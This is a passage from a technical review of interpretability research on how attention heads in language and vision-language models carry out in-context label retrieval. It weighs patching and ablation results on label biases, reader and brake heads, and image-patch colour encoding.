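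In Yu and Ananiadou's example "France: bar Cat: foo Dog:", the last position holds X% "Dog", Y% "Cat" and Z% "France". This mixture is closer to "Cat" than to "France", so the head copies "foo". The nearby example helps both because a cat is similar to a dog and because "Cat" is already part of the mixture. The matching examples are also always the nearest ones in the main experiments, so the attention figures can't separate the effect of similarity from that of position in the prompt. Yu and Ananiadou give no values for X, Y and Z, so their account could fit many patterns of attention.

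Yu and Ananiadou take the first step, in which labels collect information from the text before them, largely from earlier work. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) stopped label words in GPT2-XL and GPT-J from attending to the text before them. This changed the models' answers substantially when done in the first five layers, but had little effect when done in the last five or to random other words. This intervention supports the claim that labels collect information early. The evidence for the later step, in which the model uses that information to answer, is correlational. In deep layers, the attention a label received predicted the model's answer with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang, Li and colleagues also summed attention over all the heads in a layer, which is why Yu and Ananiadou went on to study heads separately.

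Cho, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, tested the reading step directly in Llama 3 8B, using ordinary label words. With four examples, the model scored 68.6%. Blocking the last position from reading the labels at any layer lowered the score by 10.2 percentage points, while removing the same number of random connections lowered it by 0.1. Leaving out the examples lowered it by 17.9 points. So the labels are an important route from the examples to the answer, but evidently not the only one.

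### Why models favour the more common label

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) identified two biases in GPT-3 that the hypothesis might explain. The model tends to give the label that occurs most often in the examples (majority-label bias) and the label that occurs nearest the end (recency bias). When the two conflict, recency bias can be stronger. After three positive film reviews followed by one negative, a small GPT-3 model answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time.

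The proposed explanation of majority-label bias is that a label's total attention grows with the number of positions that carry it. Suppose each "foo" position has a match score of 2, each "bar" position has a score of 0, and no other position gets any weight. With two positions for each label, "foo" receives 14.78/16.78 = 0.88 of the attention. Removing one "foo" lowers its share to 7.39/9.39 = 0.79 and raises the share for "bar" from 0.12 to 0.21.

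Yu and Ananiadou deleted the last "foo" example from their prompts and found this pattern in both models. Deleting an example is a weak test of the two-tower idea, because a softmax redistributes the weight of any deleted position, whatever the match scores measure. The deleted example was also the nearest one, so recency may have contributed to the result.

Cho and colleagues offer a different explanation. More than half of the label-reading heads they found did not favour the correct labels. Heads like these copy labels almost at random, so the most common label gets the largest total without any comparison of sentences.

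To reduce the bias, Yu and Ananiadou strengthened the rarer label. They multiplied its weighted value-output vectors in the in-context heads by 0.03 times the ratio of the larger label count to the smaller, then added the result to the model's final vector. With three "bar" examples and two "foo" examples, the multiplier is 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.045.

They tested this on balanced prompts from which they had removed one "foo" or one "bar" example. The correction shrank the resulting changes in accuracy by 29.1% in Llama-7B and 14.9% in GPT-J, which average to the reported 22%. In GPT-J, however, the changes on financial statements grew from 0.04 to 0.06. As an intervention, the correction shows that the heads' output can offset the bias. But any push towards the rarer label might do the same, so the result is weak evidence that attention caused the bias.

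*UniBias* (2024) takes the opposite approach and removes biased heads and feed-forward vectors, which improved results across 12 datasets.

### Why the order of examples matters

Yu and Ananiadou hypothesize that recency bias comes from position. A match score depends on both the positions and the meanings of the two words, and they argue that this raises the scores of later labels. This could happen in shallow layers, where the last position takes in more from nearby examples, and again in the in-context heads.

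They moved the "foo" examples to the front of the prompt, which lowered attention to "foo" and raised attention to "bar". When they then recomputed attention in the in-context heads without the effect of position, nearby labels lost attention and distant ones gained it. Unlike the label exchange, this changes the heads' calculation, so it is direct evidence that position affects their attention. Some difference between the two orders remained, which they attribute to the shallow layers. Measurements by Cho and colleagues make this plausible. In Llama 3 70B, the vectors for two texts were more similar when the texts were close together in the prompt, even if the texts were different.

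The correction uses the outputs recomputed without position. Yu and Ananiadou applied it to four orders of the same examples and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across them. It fell by 23.4% in Llama-7B and 10.6% in GPT-J, or 17% on average. Llama-7B improved most on film reviews, where the standard deviation fell from 0.30 to 0.18. GPT-J barely changed on hate speech, where it fell from 0.41 to 0.40.

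Before the correction, order strongly affected Llama-7B's accuracy on financial statements. The standard deviation across four accuracies was 0.37, which means the best and worst differed by more than 60 percentage points. The correction reduced the variation in attention by about 39%, more than twice the reduction in accuracy's variation, so much of the models' sensitivity to order probably comes from something other than how these twelve heads use position.

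## Swapping keys and values: a causal test

When Yu and Ananiadou swapped the labels in a prompt, attention and content changed together, so they could not tell which changed the answer. Gao and Gao (November 2026) separated the two effects by patching keys and values independently in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, three small models with no instruction training. Their results support the proposed division of labour, most clearly in Qwen. They also found several kinds of head that the original hypothesis did not include.

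### Prompts that differ in one place

Each prompt is a list of short sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label, and ends with an unlabelled sentence and an arrow. Most prompts have six or twelve examples, split evenly between two classes such as animals and food, and use labels with no useful meaning, such as "foo" and "bar". Gao and Gao did not study instructions, long tasks or prompts in which the model must distinguish many classes, so their account covers a narrow kind of in-context learning.

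The margin is the natural log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, measured in nats. At a margin of 2 nats, the correct label is about seven times as probable as the other.

The researchers compare each prompt with variants that match it token for token except for one planned change. One variant swaps the two labels throughout, another has a different sentence in one example, and another has a different final sentence. Because the tokens line up, the researchers can patch a key, a value or a head's output from one version into the other and measure how much of the difference in margin it accounts for.

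Gao and Gao used mean ablation to test whether the model depends on certain heads. They compared each chosen set with random heads from the same layers, then repeated the test on prompts that weren't used to choose the heads. Without the new prompts, a head could seem important just because it did well on the prompts used to select it.

### Labels act through values, sentences through keys

Exchanging the labels lowers Qwen's margin by 7.18 nats, enough to reverse the answer. Patching the keys and values at the label positions in every layer reproduces the whole change, but it would do so in any transformer, even an untrained one. The original input and its twin differ only at the label positions, so once those positions have the twin's keys and values, every other position computes exactly what it computes in the twin.

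Patching only the values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 reproduces 86% of the effect in Qwen. Those layers have 72 groups of heads with shared keys and values, and three of these groups account for about half of the effect.

For the second experiment, Gao and Gao kept the labels and replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class, so that "foo" might follow a complaint instead of a compliment. This lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, and patching the label positions in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 2.35 of them. Gao and Gao credit the 2.35 to the keys, but their table of effects describes the patch as keys and values together. The clean comparison comes from the eight heads that most sharply prefer labels of the matching class:

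| Patched from the twin in Qwen3-4B | Labels exchanged | One sentence changed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −7.18 | −2.87 |
| Values of eight heads | −2.16 | +0.10 |
| Keys of eight heads | +0.56 | −0.55 |

In the same eight heads, the label acts through the values and the sentence's class acts through the keys. No example moved, so position can't explain the second result, whereas it could in Yu and Ananiadou's prompts. But exchanging the labels also changes the keys enough to have an effect (+0.56), so the keys contain some information about the label.

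Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, and no patch from the replacement sentence changed it by more than 0.06 nats. The keys therefore seem to carry the class and little else that affects the answer.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows why this control is needed. Quirke moved a head's output from a prompt about adding times to one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the output came from a prompt with the same computation as the target, so the first increase is not evidence of a transfer of addition. The head had passed the usual tests: removing its group hurt performance, its output contained readable task information, and restoring that output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage.

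The evidence from the other two models is weaker. In SmolLM3, patching the label positions in layers 21 to 29 carried 2.94 of the 5.55 nats lost when the labels were exchanged, but this patch included both keys and values. For Llama, the only reported patch for exchanged labels is the one that must succeed by construction. Changing a sentence lowered Llama's margin by 0.23 nats. Patching keys and values together carried 0.15 nats in layers 7 to 13, 0.15 in layers 14 to 20, and almost nothing in earlier or later layers. So the class information passes through Llama's label positions in the middle layers, but these figures don't show whether keys or values carry it.

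Experiments on other tasks independently support the split. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention with layers that work in other ways, such as looking only at nearby text. After reading "Anna Oslo", such a model can complete a later "Anna" with "Oslo" if the key at "Oslo" contains information about "Anna". When Cheng and colleagues disrupted this information and then restored only the key, the models recovered between 83% and 100% of the lost performance in seven settings, far more than when the value or the query was restored.

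Researchers can also change only which position a head reads. In a task about objects in boxes, *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) replaced only the attention pattern of a group of heads with the pattern from a prompt that required reading a different position. This raised the logit of the object at that position by 6.79.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found the two steps at different depths. They gave Llama-3-70B stories about two characters filling containers with drinks, and patched in the whole residual stream at the last position from a second story, which had different drinks in a different order. From layer 34 to layer 52, the patch changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", the other drink in the original story. After layer 56, it changed the answer to "tea", the answer from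 the second story. The stream apparently holds a reference to a place first and its content later. This fits a query followed by a value, although the experiment did not patch keys and values separately.

### From the sentence to the answer

A label position can supply the class of its sentence only after earlier heads have written the class there. In Qwen, about twenty "writer" heads in layers 10 to 23 do this by attending from each label to the words of its sentence and adding the class to the label's residual stream. No single writer accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and the top twenty together account for 64–92%. Removing six of them does no more harm than removing six random heads.

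The writer heads encode the class along a single direction for each task, so Gao and Gao could add it by hand. They did this on tasks that Qwen never learned from examples, such as labelling words by parity. Adding the direction at both the labels and the last position raised accuracy from 50% to 71%, while adding it at only one of them had almost no effect. Gao and Gao had to supply the classes themselves, so the model hadn't learned the rule. But the result shows that the later heads can do the matching once the class information is present at both the labels and the last position.

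Head 10 in layer 22 and head 26 in layer 23 normally supply much of the class information at the last position. Replacing their outputs with those from a twin prompt whose final sentence belongs to the other class produces 40% of the change in the margin. The two heads encode the class in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one used at the labels (a cosine of 0.07). This fits Yu and Ananiadou's comparison of the query and key matrices to two towers, since these matrices can turn two different codes into vectors that match.

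About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers then attend from the last position to labels whose keys match, and copy their values. Removing twenty of these heads lowers the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads changes it by 0.02.

#### A formula for the readers' attention

Gao and Gao predicted a reader's total attention to the matching labels from the softmax. Suppose the prompt has N labels, n of them matching, and that matching labels have a match score of L and the others a score of 0. If C stands for the contribution of every other position to the softmax's denominator, the share of attention on matching labels is

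m = n·eᴸ / (n·eᴸ + (N − n) + C)

With invented values of L = 2 and C = 20, splitting twelve labels into two classes gives n = 6 and m = 44.3/70.3 = 0.63, while splitting them into six classes gives n = 2 and m = 14.8/44.8 = 0.33.

With constants fitted for each head, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention in 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. The same constants also predicted attention in prompts with one example per class, with median errors of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. They failed on prompts with eighteen examples, where the errors rose to 0.15 and 0.13 and the formula nearly always predicted too much attention. Each head's total attention to matching labels barely grew in the longer prompts. One head's total was 0.18 with six matching labels and 0.19 with nine.

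This limits Yu and Ananiadou's explanation of majority-label bias, which relies on a label getting more attention when it occurs more often. In these heads, more frequent labels do get more attention when prompts are the same length, but lengthening a prompt with more examples mostly spreads a fixed amount of attention over more positions.

#### The gate and the attention sink

Most text contains no labelled examples, so a model that always copied an earlier word after an arrow would usually be wrong. Qwen retrieves the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two and 96% with six. Gao and Gao traced this improvement to a signal they call the gate, which depends on whether any label has occurred twice.

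Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 attend from each label to earlier copies of the same word. Other heads, in layers 20 to 23, collect the result at the last position as one direction in the residual stream. On this direction, prompts with repeated labels score about +18 and prompts without them about −21. Removing the sixteen heads lowers the score for prompts with repeated labels to −0.3, so roughly half of the signal comes from a source that Gao and Gao have not identified.

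The gate works mainly by changing how much attention the readers give to the first position in the prompt, called the attention sink. When no label repeats, one of the sharpest readers gives the sink 0.91 of its attention, and adding the gate signal lowers this to 0.37. Across three sharp readers, the signal lowers the sink's match score relative to the matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65, but widens the gap between matching and other labels by less than 0.5. The query-key match therefore both compares sentences and controls whether a head reads the labels at all.

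A head needs a sink because its attention weights must add up to 1, even when there is nothing useful to read. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this for a task in which a model must output the average of earlier tokens after a trigger and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that does this accurately must put nearly all its attention on the first token whenever there is no trigger. Attention without softmax normalisation can solve the same task with no sink.

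In the small trained models of *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), the sink's value is close to zero, so a head that attends there adds almost nothing. The sink's value has more effect in Qwen3-4B, where the sink is the first word of the prompt. Replacing that value with the one from another prompt lowers the margin by 1.50 nats.

Only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the answer passes through the queries of the twenty readers that Gao and Gao tested. A wider search found no second route. The rest of the effect may be spread across many other heads that each respond weakly to the signal, or the method may have failed to remove the signal completely from the readers.

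#### Heads that oppose the latest label

Another 24 heads, in layers 22 to 34, write against the label that occurred most recently. Gao and Gao call them brakes. Removing them raises the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while removing random heads raises it by 0.22. Earlier work had found similar heads in GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (2023) replaced the input that two such heads received from earlier copying heads, and the two heads stopped attending more to one name than the other, which showed that their attention had depended on what the earlier heads were copying.

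The brakes help explain recency bias. The readers' match scores are 0.5 to 0.85 higher for the last label than for the first, as Yu and Ananiadou's account would predict, and without the brakes Qwen favours whichever label came last. With the brakes, reordering the examples leaves the average margin unchanged, but it still shifts the margin by more than a nat on half the prompts.

Training on prompts with many examples did not strengthen the brakes, although Gao and Gao expected it to because recency bias does more harm in such prompts. Removing the brakes after this training raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 after similar training on prompts with few examples.

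### Why so many heads share the work

No head in Qwen directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. When the correct class changes, 14 heads supply half of the direct change in the margin, and 46 supply 80%. A single reader attends somewhat more to the right class, so Gao and Gao argue that the heads have the information but their output is too weak.

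Their own experiment shows that strength is only part of the reason. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. Removing seventeen other readers lowered it by 0.89 nats, and quadrupling the output of the remaining three recovered only about half of the loss, so the seventeen must have supplied something that the three could not. The 0.2 nats figure was also measured on the trained model, so it can't explain why training produced many weak heads instead of a few strong ones.

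Direct contributions also understate the readers' effect. On prompts with twelve examples and an average margin of 0.68 nats, attention in layers 30 to 35 adds 0.66 nats and attention in the main reader layers, 21 to 29, only 0.14. Feed-forward layers subtract a little. But when Gao and Gao patched in the outputs of twenty readers from a twin with the classes flipped, the patch reproduced 60% of the total change. Much of the readers' effect therefore passes through later heads and feed-forward layers. For finding where the label comes from, a score that measures only direct effects, such as log-probability increase, would rank many of the later heads too high and the readers too low.

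Gao and Gao also tested whether their named heads were enough by replacing the outputs of all other heads at the last position. The result depended heavily on the replacement. With averages taken from ordinary text, keeping 67 named heads did no better than keeping random heads or none. With averages from similar prompts, the named heads did clearly better than random ones, and a larger set of 79 kept most of the margin. An early version of the test took replacements from a prompt with the same sentences but different labels, and correcting this reversed one of the results for SmolLM3. The corrected test covers only how the model reads the labels, because all heads still worked normally at earlier positions.

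### Other models, labels and sizes

All three models have readers whose outputs carry much of the answer. When the labels are rare words, patching twenty readers from a twin with the classes flipped reproduces 60% of the change in Qwen, all of it in SmolLM3 and 45% in Llama. The readers' locations and their routes to the output differ between models. In Llama, the readers affect the output directly rather than through later layers. Two heads encode the final sentence's class in Qwen, while many heads do so in the other models.

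Llama's gate is weaker than Qwen's. Llama still gives a label on 67% of prompts without a repeated label, compared with 10% for Qwen. Removing the heads that detect repeats changes the gate signal in the expected direction in all three models, but the answers change as predicted only in Qwen.

The Llama results also show the limits of ranking heads one at a time. Of the 288 heads in the upper layers, 271 change the margin by 0.03 nats or less when removed alone, and none changes it by more than 0.12. But removing the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raises the margin by 1.90 nats, and removing the 20 highest-ranked readers together lowers it by 0.56. Removing random sets of heads has little or no effect.

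Which heads affect the answer also depends on the labels. When the labels are ordinary words such as "animal" and "food", another 110 heads in Qwen affect it. Many of these heads attend to the same places when the labels are arbitrary, such as "foo" and "bar", but then they barely affect the answer. A ranking made with arbitrary labels would leave out most of them.

#### Labels with the wrong meaning

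When the labels are ordinary words, the examples can contradict what those words usually mean. If the examples label animals "food" and food "animal", a model that follows the examples should do the same. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that only large models could follow swapped labels like these, while smaller ones kept to the words' usual meanings.

Gao and Gao measured both influences in four sizes of Qwen3. Half the sum of the margins with normal and exchanged labels gives the part that follows the examples, and half their difference gives the part that follows the words' meaning. They also removed upper-layer heads one at a time and added up the effects of those that clearly helped (readers) or hindered (brakes):

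| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part that follows the examples | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Part that follows word meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Margin with exchanged labels | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.35 | +1.05 |
| Readers: number and total effect | 70, −2.08 | 48, −2.60 | 89, −4.69 | 103, −5.94 |
| Brakes: number and total effect | 13, +0.82 | 13, +1.21 | 56, +3.76 | 32, +3.27 |

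The smallest model already has readers, brakes and a working gate. As model size increases, the influence of the examples grows faster than that of word meaning. Gao and Gao emphasise the brakes on word meaning, whose total effect rises from 1.7 to 4.0 nats as the margin for exchanged labels also rises. But the readers' total effect rises with each increase in model size too, so we can't tell from four models whether the readers or these brakes matter more. The head counts aren't directly comparable because the search covered 288 heads in the two smaller models and 640 in the two larger ones. Gao and Gao had predicted that the total effect of all brakes would rise with each increase in model size, but it fell between 4B and 8B.

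The positive margin at 8B seems to conflict with *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which tested open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and found no predictions that counted as correct under inverted labels. However, the tasks and measures differ. Gao and Gao used twelve examples of simple contrasts, such as English and Spanish, and compared only the two labels' log-probabilities.

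In the two larger Qwen models, the five strongest readers have the same layer and head numbers, and so do the five strongest brakes. The two smaller models share their top two brakes and nine reader positions. This agreement is surprising because a head's number within its layer has no meaning of its own. It could come from the models' starting weights or the order of their training data, but the experiments don't show which.

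Instruction training left the circuit largely in place. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao kept only 189 heads found in the base model. These heads preserved 79% of the part of the margin that follows the examples, while random heads preserved none. Both that part and the part that follows word meaning had grown by about 2.5 times, though Gao and Gao had expected only the word-meaning part to grow.

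#### Growing a gate from scratch

To find out why a model develops a gate, Gao and Gao trained small four-layer transformers, with eight heads per layer, on an artificial version of the task. These models learned to store classes at the label positions and read them with one or two heads in the last layer. They did not develop a gate, even when half of the training prompts had no repeated label, because the examples in those prompts still predicted the answer.

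Gao and Gao then changed the task so that when no label repeated, the answer was unpredictable and copying a label from the examples was never right. Four of five models learned the task, and all four developed a signal for repetition. Pushing the signal towards "no repeats" cut the margin from about 9 nats to about 1 in two of these models, and pushing it the other way raised a low margin in two. No model responded fully in both directions, so the signal is probably only part of what opens the gate.

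## Naming an animal's colour from a sentence and from a photograph

In November 2024, Yu and Ananiadou asked whether a vision-language model finds an answer in a picture the way a language model finds one in a sentence. They compared Vicuna, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, with LLaVA, which connects the image encoder CLIP to a copy of Vicuna. A single matrix converts CLIP's patch vectors into vectors that the copy can process. LLaVA's developers then trained the copy further on questions about images, a step called visual instruction tuning. Because LLaVA uses a copy of Vicuna, each of Vicuna's heads has a counterpart in LLaVA.

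### One fact in two forms

Yu and Ananiadou took 1,000 animal photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. LLaVA received a photograph and a question such as "What is the color of the dog?" Vicuna received the same fact in words: "Dog is brown. Q: What is the color of the dog? A:".

The hypothesis applies the two-tower idea to both the sentence and the photograph. In the sentence, "brown" takes the place of the label. Its position collects information about "dog" in shallow layers, and deeper heads compare this information with the animal in the question and extract the colour. The photograph needs no collecting step, because a patch that shows part of the dog also shows its colour.

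To test whether a vector contains a word, they projected the vector onto the vocabulary and noted the word's rank. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by that rank, so first place scores 1, second place 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. The mean reciprocal rank is the average over all prompts. Top ranks dominate this average, so a word that comes first in half the prompts and thousandth in the rest scores about 0.5, the same as a word that always comes second. The attention weight does not affect the measure, because multiplying a vector by a positive number leaves the order of the words unchanged.

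In Vicuna, the position of the colour word supplied 99.82% of the log-probability increase. In the value-output vectors there, the correct colour had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.463, compared with 0.002 for a random colour. In the vectors entering the layer at that position, the animal scored 0.756, compared with 0.001 for a different animal. When the sentence named another animal, that animal's score rose to 0.715 and the original's fell to 0.002. The position of "brown" therefore picks up the animal's name from before it.

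Attention to the colour word averaged 0.768 when the sentence and the question named the same animal. It fell to 0.268 with a different animal in the sentence and to 0.279 with a different animal in the question. The second change is more informative because it leaves the key and the value-output vector at "brown" unchanged, so the fall must come from the new query or from words in the question competing for attention.

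However, these prompts contain only one animal and one colour, so a head that copied the only colour word would be right every time. The results show that the heads attend less when the names don't match, but not that they can pick the right colour when a prompt contains both a brown dog and a white cat.

### The photograph

For images, Yu and Ananiadou computed the log-probability increase at every position and kept the top twenty. These are 3.5% of LLaVA's 576 patches. They then repeated the text measurements there:

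| Measurement | Vicuna, text | LLaVA, image |
|---|---|---|
| Right colour in value-output vectors (mean reciprocal rank) | 0.463 | 0.719 |
| Random colour | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| Right colour's logit minus random colour's | 2.56 | 0.09 |
| Right animal in vectors entering the layer (mean reciprocal rank) | 0.756 | 0.318 |
| Different animal | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Attention, question about the same animal | 0.768 | 0.807 |
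| Attention, question about another animal | 0.279 | 0.564 |

The image column gives attention summed over the twenty positions. LLaVA was also asked "What is the animal in this picture?", and the animal's patches received 0.74 of the attention.

Another test, which has no counterpart in text, compared the patch vectors before the first layer of the language backbone with Vicuna's word embeddings. At the top twenty positions, the right colour scored 0.455 and a random colour 0.013, while the right animal scored 0.076 and a random animal 0.0003. At randomly chosen positions, the right colour scored only 0.003 and the right animal 0.004. Vicuna's vocabulary can therefore be used to read a patch before any layer of Vicuna has processed it.

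Yu and Ananiadou conclude that the patch vectors already encode both colour and animal, but the evidence is much better for colour. The animal's score of 0.076 means its name is rarely near the top. The same measure reaches 0.318 deeper in the model, so the backbone's own layers probably help identify the animal. CLIP mixes information between patches, so a vector from the dog's ear may also contain information about the rest of the photograph.

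### How much the selection explains

Choosing heads by log-probability increase favours those that write the answer. For images, Yu and Ananiadou also used log-probability increase to pick the best 20 of 576 patches, so the higher score for images (0.719, against 0.463 for sentences) doesn't mean that LLaVA reads colours more cleanly than Vicuna. The random colour is a weak control because nobody selected patches for it. A better control would be to pick the 20 patches that most favour "green" in a picture of a brown dog and check how high "green" ranks in them.

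Taken alone, the logit difference of 2.56 for text makes the right colour 13 times as likely as the random one, while the 0.09 for the photograph makes it only 1.09 times as likely. But attention weight affects this measure, and in the photograph the weight is spread over twenty patches. Yu and Ananiadou don't say whether 0.09 is a total or an average per patch. If it is an average, the twenty patches add up to about 1.8, which is not far from the figure for text. If it is a total, these heads promote the right colour only slightly more than the random one, despite the right colour's high reciprocal rank. The random colour ranks higher in images than in text (0.017 instead of 0.002), which suggests that the vectors also promote colour words in general.

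Selection also affects the attention figures, because a patch's score includes its attention weight. The top twenty patches therefore already get a lot of attention, and almost any change to the question would tend to lower their share. Rewording the question without changing the animal would have shown how large this effect is. Even without allowing for it, attention falls by only 30% in images, compared with 64% in text, for the same change of question. The top patches still get more than half of the heads' attention when the question is about a different animal from the one they show. A head that mostly attends to whichever animal stands out, and adjusts a little to the question, would produce the same numbers.

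Selection does not explain where the patches lie or what their vectors contain before the first layer. The evidence for their location is a set of heat maps for 200 examples, which Yu and Ananiadou inspected one by one. They report that the strongest patches belong to the animal, such as the dog's head. COCO includes outlines of its objects, so they could have counted how many top patches fall inside the animal's outline, which would have been more convincing than a judgement by eye.

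It is also unclear whether the vectors hold the colour visible in the photograph or the animal's typical colour. Elephants are grey and sheep are usually white, so a model can often name an animal's colour once it has recognised the animal. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tested three vision-language models on the visible colour of objects in pictures where the right answer was grey. The models got only 15–23% right, probably in part because they sometimes gave the object's typical colour instead. In ordinary photographs of animals, the visible and typical colours usually match.

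*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) used altered pictures to separate them. It ran nine models on pairs such as a blue banana and a yellow one, and patched internal vectors between the two runs. Patching the text positions changed 0–2% of the answers. In the three larger versions of these models, patching the image positions alone had the same effect as patching everything. This is good causal evidence that the image positions carry the colour that decides the answer, which the LLaVA experiments had only suggested.

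### Changing queries, keys and values one at a time

Yu and Ananiadou changed the question and found that attention fell, but they did not change the query, key or value separately, which is necessary to show the division of labour between them. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* makes these separate changes in Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer vision-language model.

Each picture is a strip of four panels, each holding a shape with a letter inside. The model answers questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The experimenters ran the model on two different strips with different questions and copied one kind of internal value from the second run into the first. They built the pairs so that each kind of information, if copied, would produce a different letter. They also made a version with coloured circles, where the question asks for the letter inside the red one. For this version they reused the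 same heads without a new search.

| Copied from the second run | Letter the model should then give | Shapes | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries at the word "star" or "red", 8 heads | The one for the second question, in the first picture | 81.0% | 98.9% |
| Image keys read from that word, 8 heads | The one in the panel where the second picture has the star or red circle | 83.1% | 99.8% |
| Both of these | The one in the panel that answers the second question in the second picture | 95.0% | 100.0% |
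| Queries at the last position, 32 heads | The same | 74.0% | 92.1% |
| Image values read from the last position, 32 heads | The second picture's letter, from the panel that was right in the first | 93.7% | 99.6% |

All the letters come from the first picture except in the last row. Random heads from the same layers almost never produced these changes with shapes, and did so at most 4.0% of the time with colours.

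The queries carry what the question asks for, the keys carry what each panel shows, and the values carry the content to report. This supports Yu and Ananiadou's division of roles with a stronger test than theirs, in a model released after their study.

It also changes the order of events. In their account, the last position holds the animal from the question and compares it with the animal in each patch. In Qwen3-VL, heads compare content earlier, at the word "star". Those heads pass on a location. When they read the other picture's values instead, 95.4% of answers stay the same, because the panels are in the same places in both pictures. A second group of heads moves the location to the last position, and a third group uses it to find the panel and read the letter, so the final match is by location. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) similarly separates heads that compute an object's position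 from heads that read its features.

The LLaVA results are consistent with either order. The query at the last position could hold an animal or the place where an earlier head found one, and changing "dog" to "cat" in the question would change the query in both cases. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by using a photograph with both animals and moving only the keys.

Yu and Ananiadou measured only what the last position reads, so their method would miss colour information that first passed through the question's words. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested how often this happens. They replaced the vectors at the question's positions with those from a run on a different picture, and checked which picture the answer matched. In Qwen3-VL-4B, answers about what an object is matched the original picture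 in 97–100% of cases, so the last position reads this information directly from the patches. Answers about how two objects are placed matched the other picture in 91–98% of cases, so that information passes through the question's text first. They found the same two routes in LLaVA-1.5. Adding a list of possible answers to the prompt shifted object questions towards the route through the text.

They did not test colour. The banana experiment did, and patching the text positions had almost no effect. That result is consistent with the location passing through the question's words in Qwen3-VL. If both bananas are in the same place, the location is the same in both runs, so patching it changes nothing.

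These routes can replace each other, which matters when testing heads by removing them. Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route and found that models often still answered correctly through the text. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, cutting the 32 final heads off from the image left 88.2% of answers right, because positions between the shape word and the end had also received information about the letter. Blocking both routes left 2.6% right.

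### The heads Vicuna and LLaVA share

Yu and Ananiadou also ranked all 1,024 heads in three settings, with each head's importance given as a percentage. Eight of the top ten heads for text are the same in Vicuna and LLaVA, and the two missing from each list are in the other model's top twenty. Within LLaVA, eight of the top ten are the same for text and for images. Two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average, so neither overlap is an accident. These seven heads appear in all three lists (19_6 means head 6 in layer 19):

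| Head | Vicuna, text | LLaVA, text | LLaVA, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19_15 | 8.6% | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| 20_27 | 7.3% | 6.8% | 4.2% |
| 18_31 | 7.3% | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| 22_27 | 5.6% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 19_6 | 5.0% | 6.2% | 19.4% |
| 22_17 | 4.9% | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| 15_19 | 4.7% | 5.0% | 6.9% |

The heads on the list change less than their order does. Head 19_15 ranks first for text in both models but seventh for images, while head 19_6 rises from 6.2% to 19.4% and becomes the most important head for images by a wide margin. Yu and Ananiadou describe importance as more concentrated for images, which is true only of the first few heads. In LLaVA, the top three account for 36% with images and 22% with text, but the top ten account for 55–58% in all three settings.

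They conclude from these lists that visual instruction tuning enhances abilities Vicuna already had, but the figures support a weaker claim. Only the comparison between Vicuna and LLaVA on text isolates the effect of the training, and there head 19_6 rises from 5.0% to 6.2%. The jump to 19.4% comes from replacing the sentence with a photograph in the same trained model. It is also unsurprising that a model fine-tuned from Vicuna still uses Vicuna's heads for a text task. Showing that training strengthened head 19_6 for images would require a comparison with a version of LLaVA that has a trained connector and Vicuna's original weights.

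Later work makes the general idea more plausible. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) studied whole layers in several vision-language models. It found that visual instruction tuning feeds visual features into the backbone's middle layers, bypassing the early ones, and strengthens processing that was already there. Fine-tuning only the middle layers matched fine-tuning the whole backbone on vision-centred tests.

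Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, gave four models several photographs at once and ranked heads by how reliably their attention picked out the one containing a named object. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B have the same language backbone but different image encoders and training data, and they share 86 of their top 100 heads. Their 4B versions share 80. Since separate training on different images led to nearly the same heads, the backbone must largely determine which heads find the named object. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) also reports small sets of heads that link a description to an image region, in eleven models built on eight backbones.

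Park and colleagues then ranked the heads again, this time by whether a small trained network could tell from a head's output which photograph was correct. Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 heads were on both lists, and removing those did the most consistent damage. Many heads therefore attend to the correct photograph but don't identify it in their output. Yu and Ananiadou chose heads by their output and measured attention afterwards, so their sample leaves out such heads.

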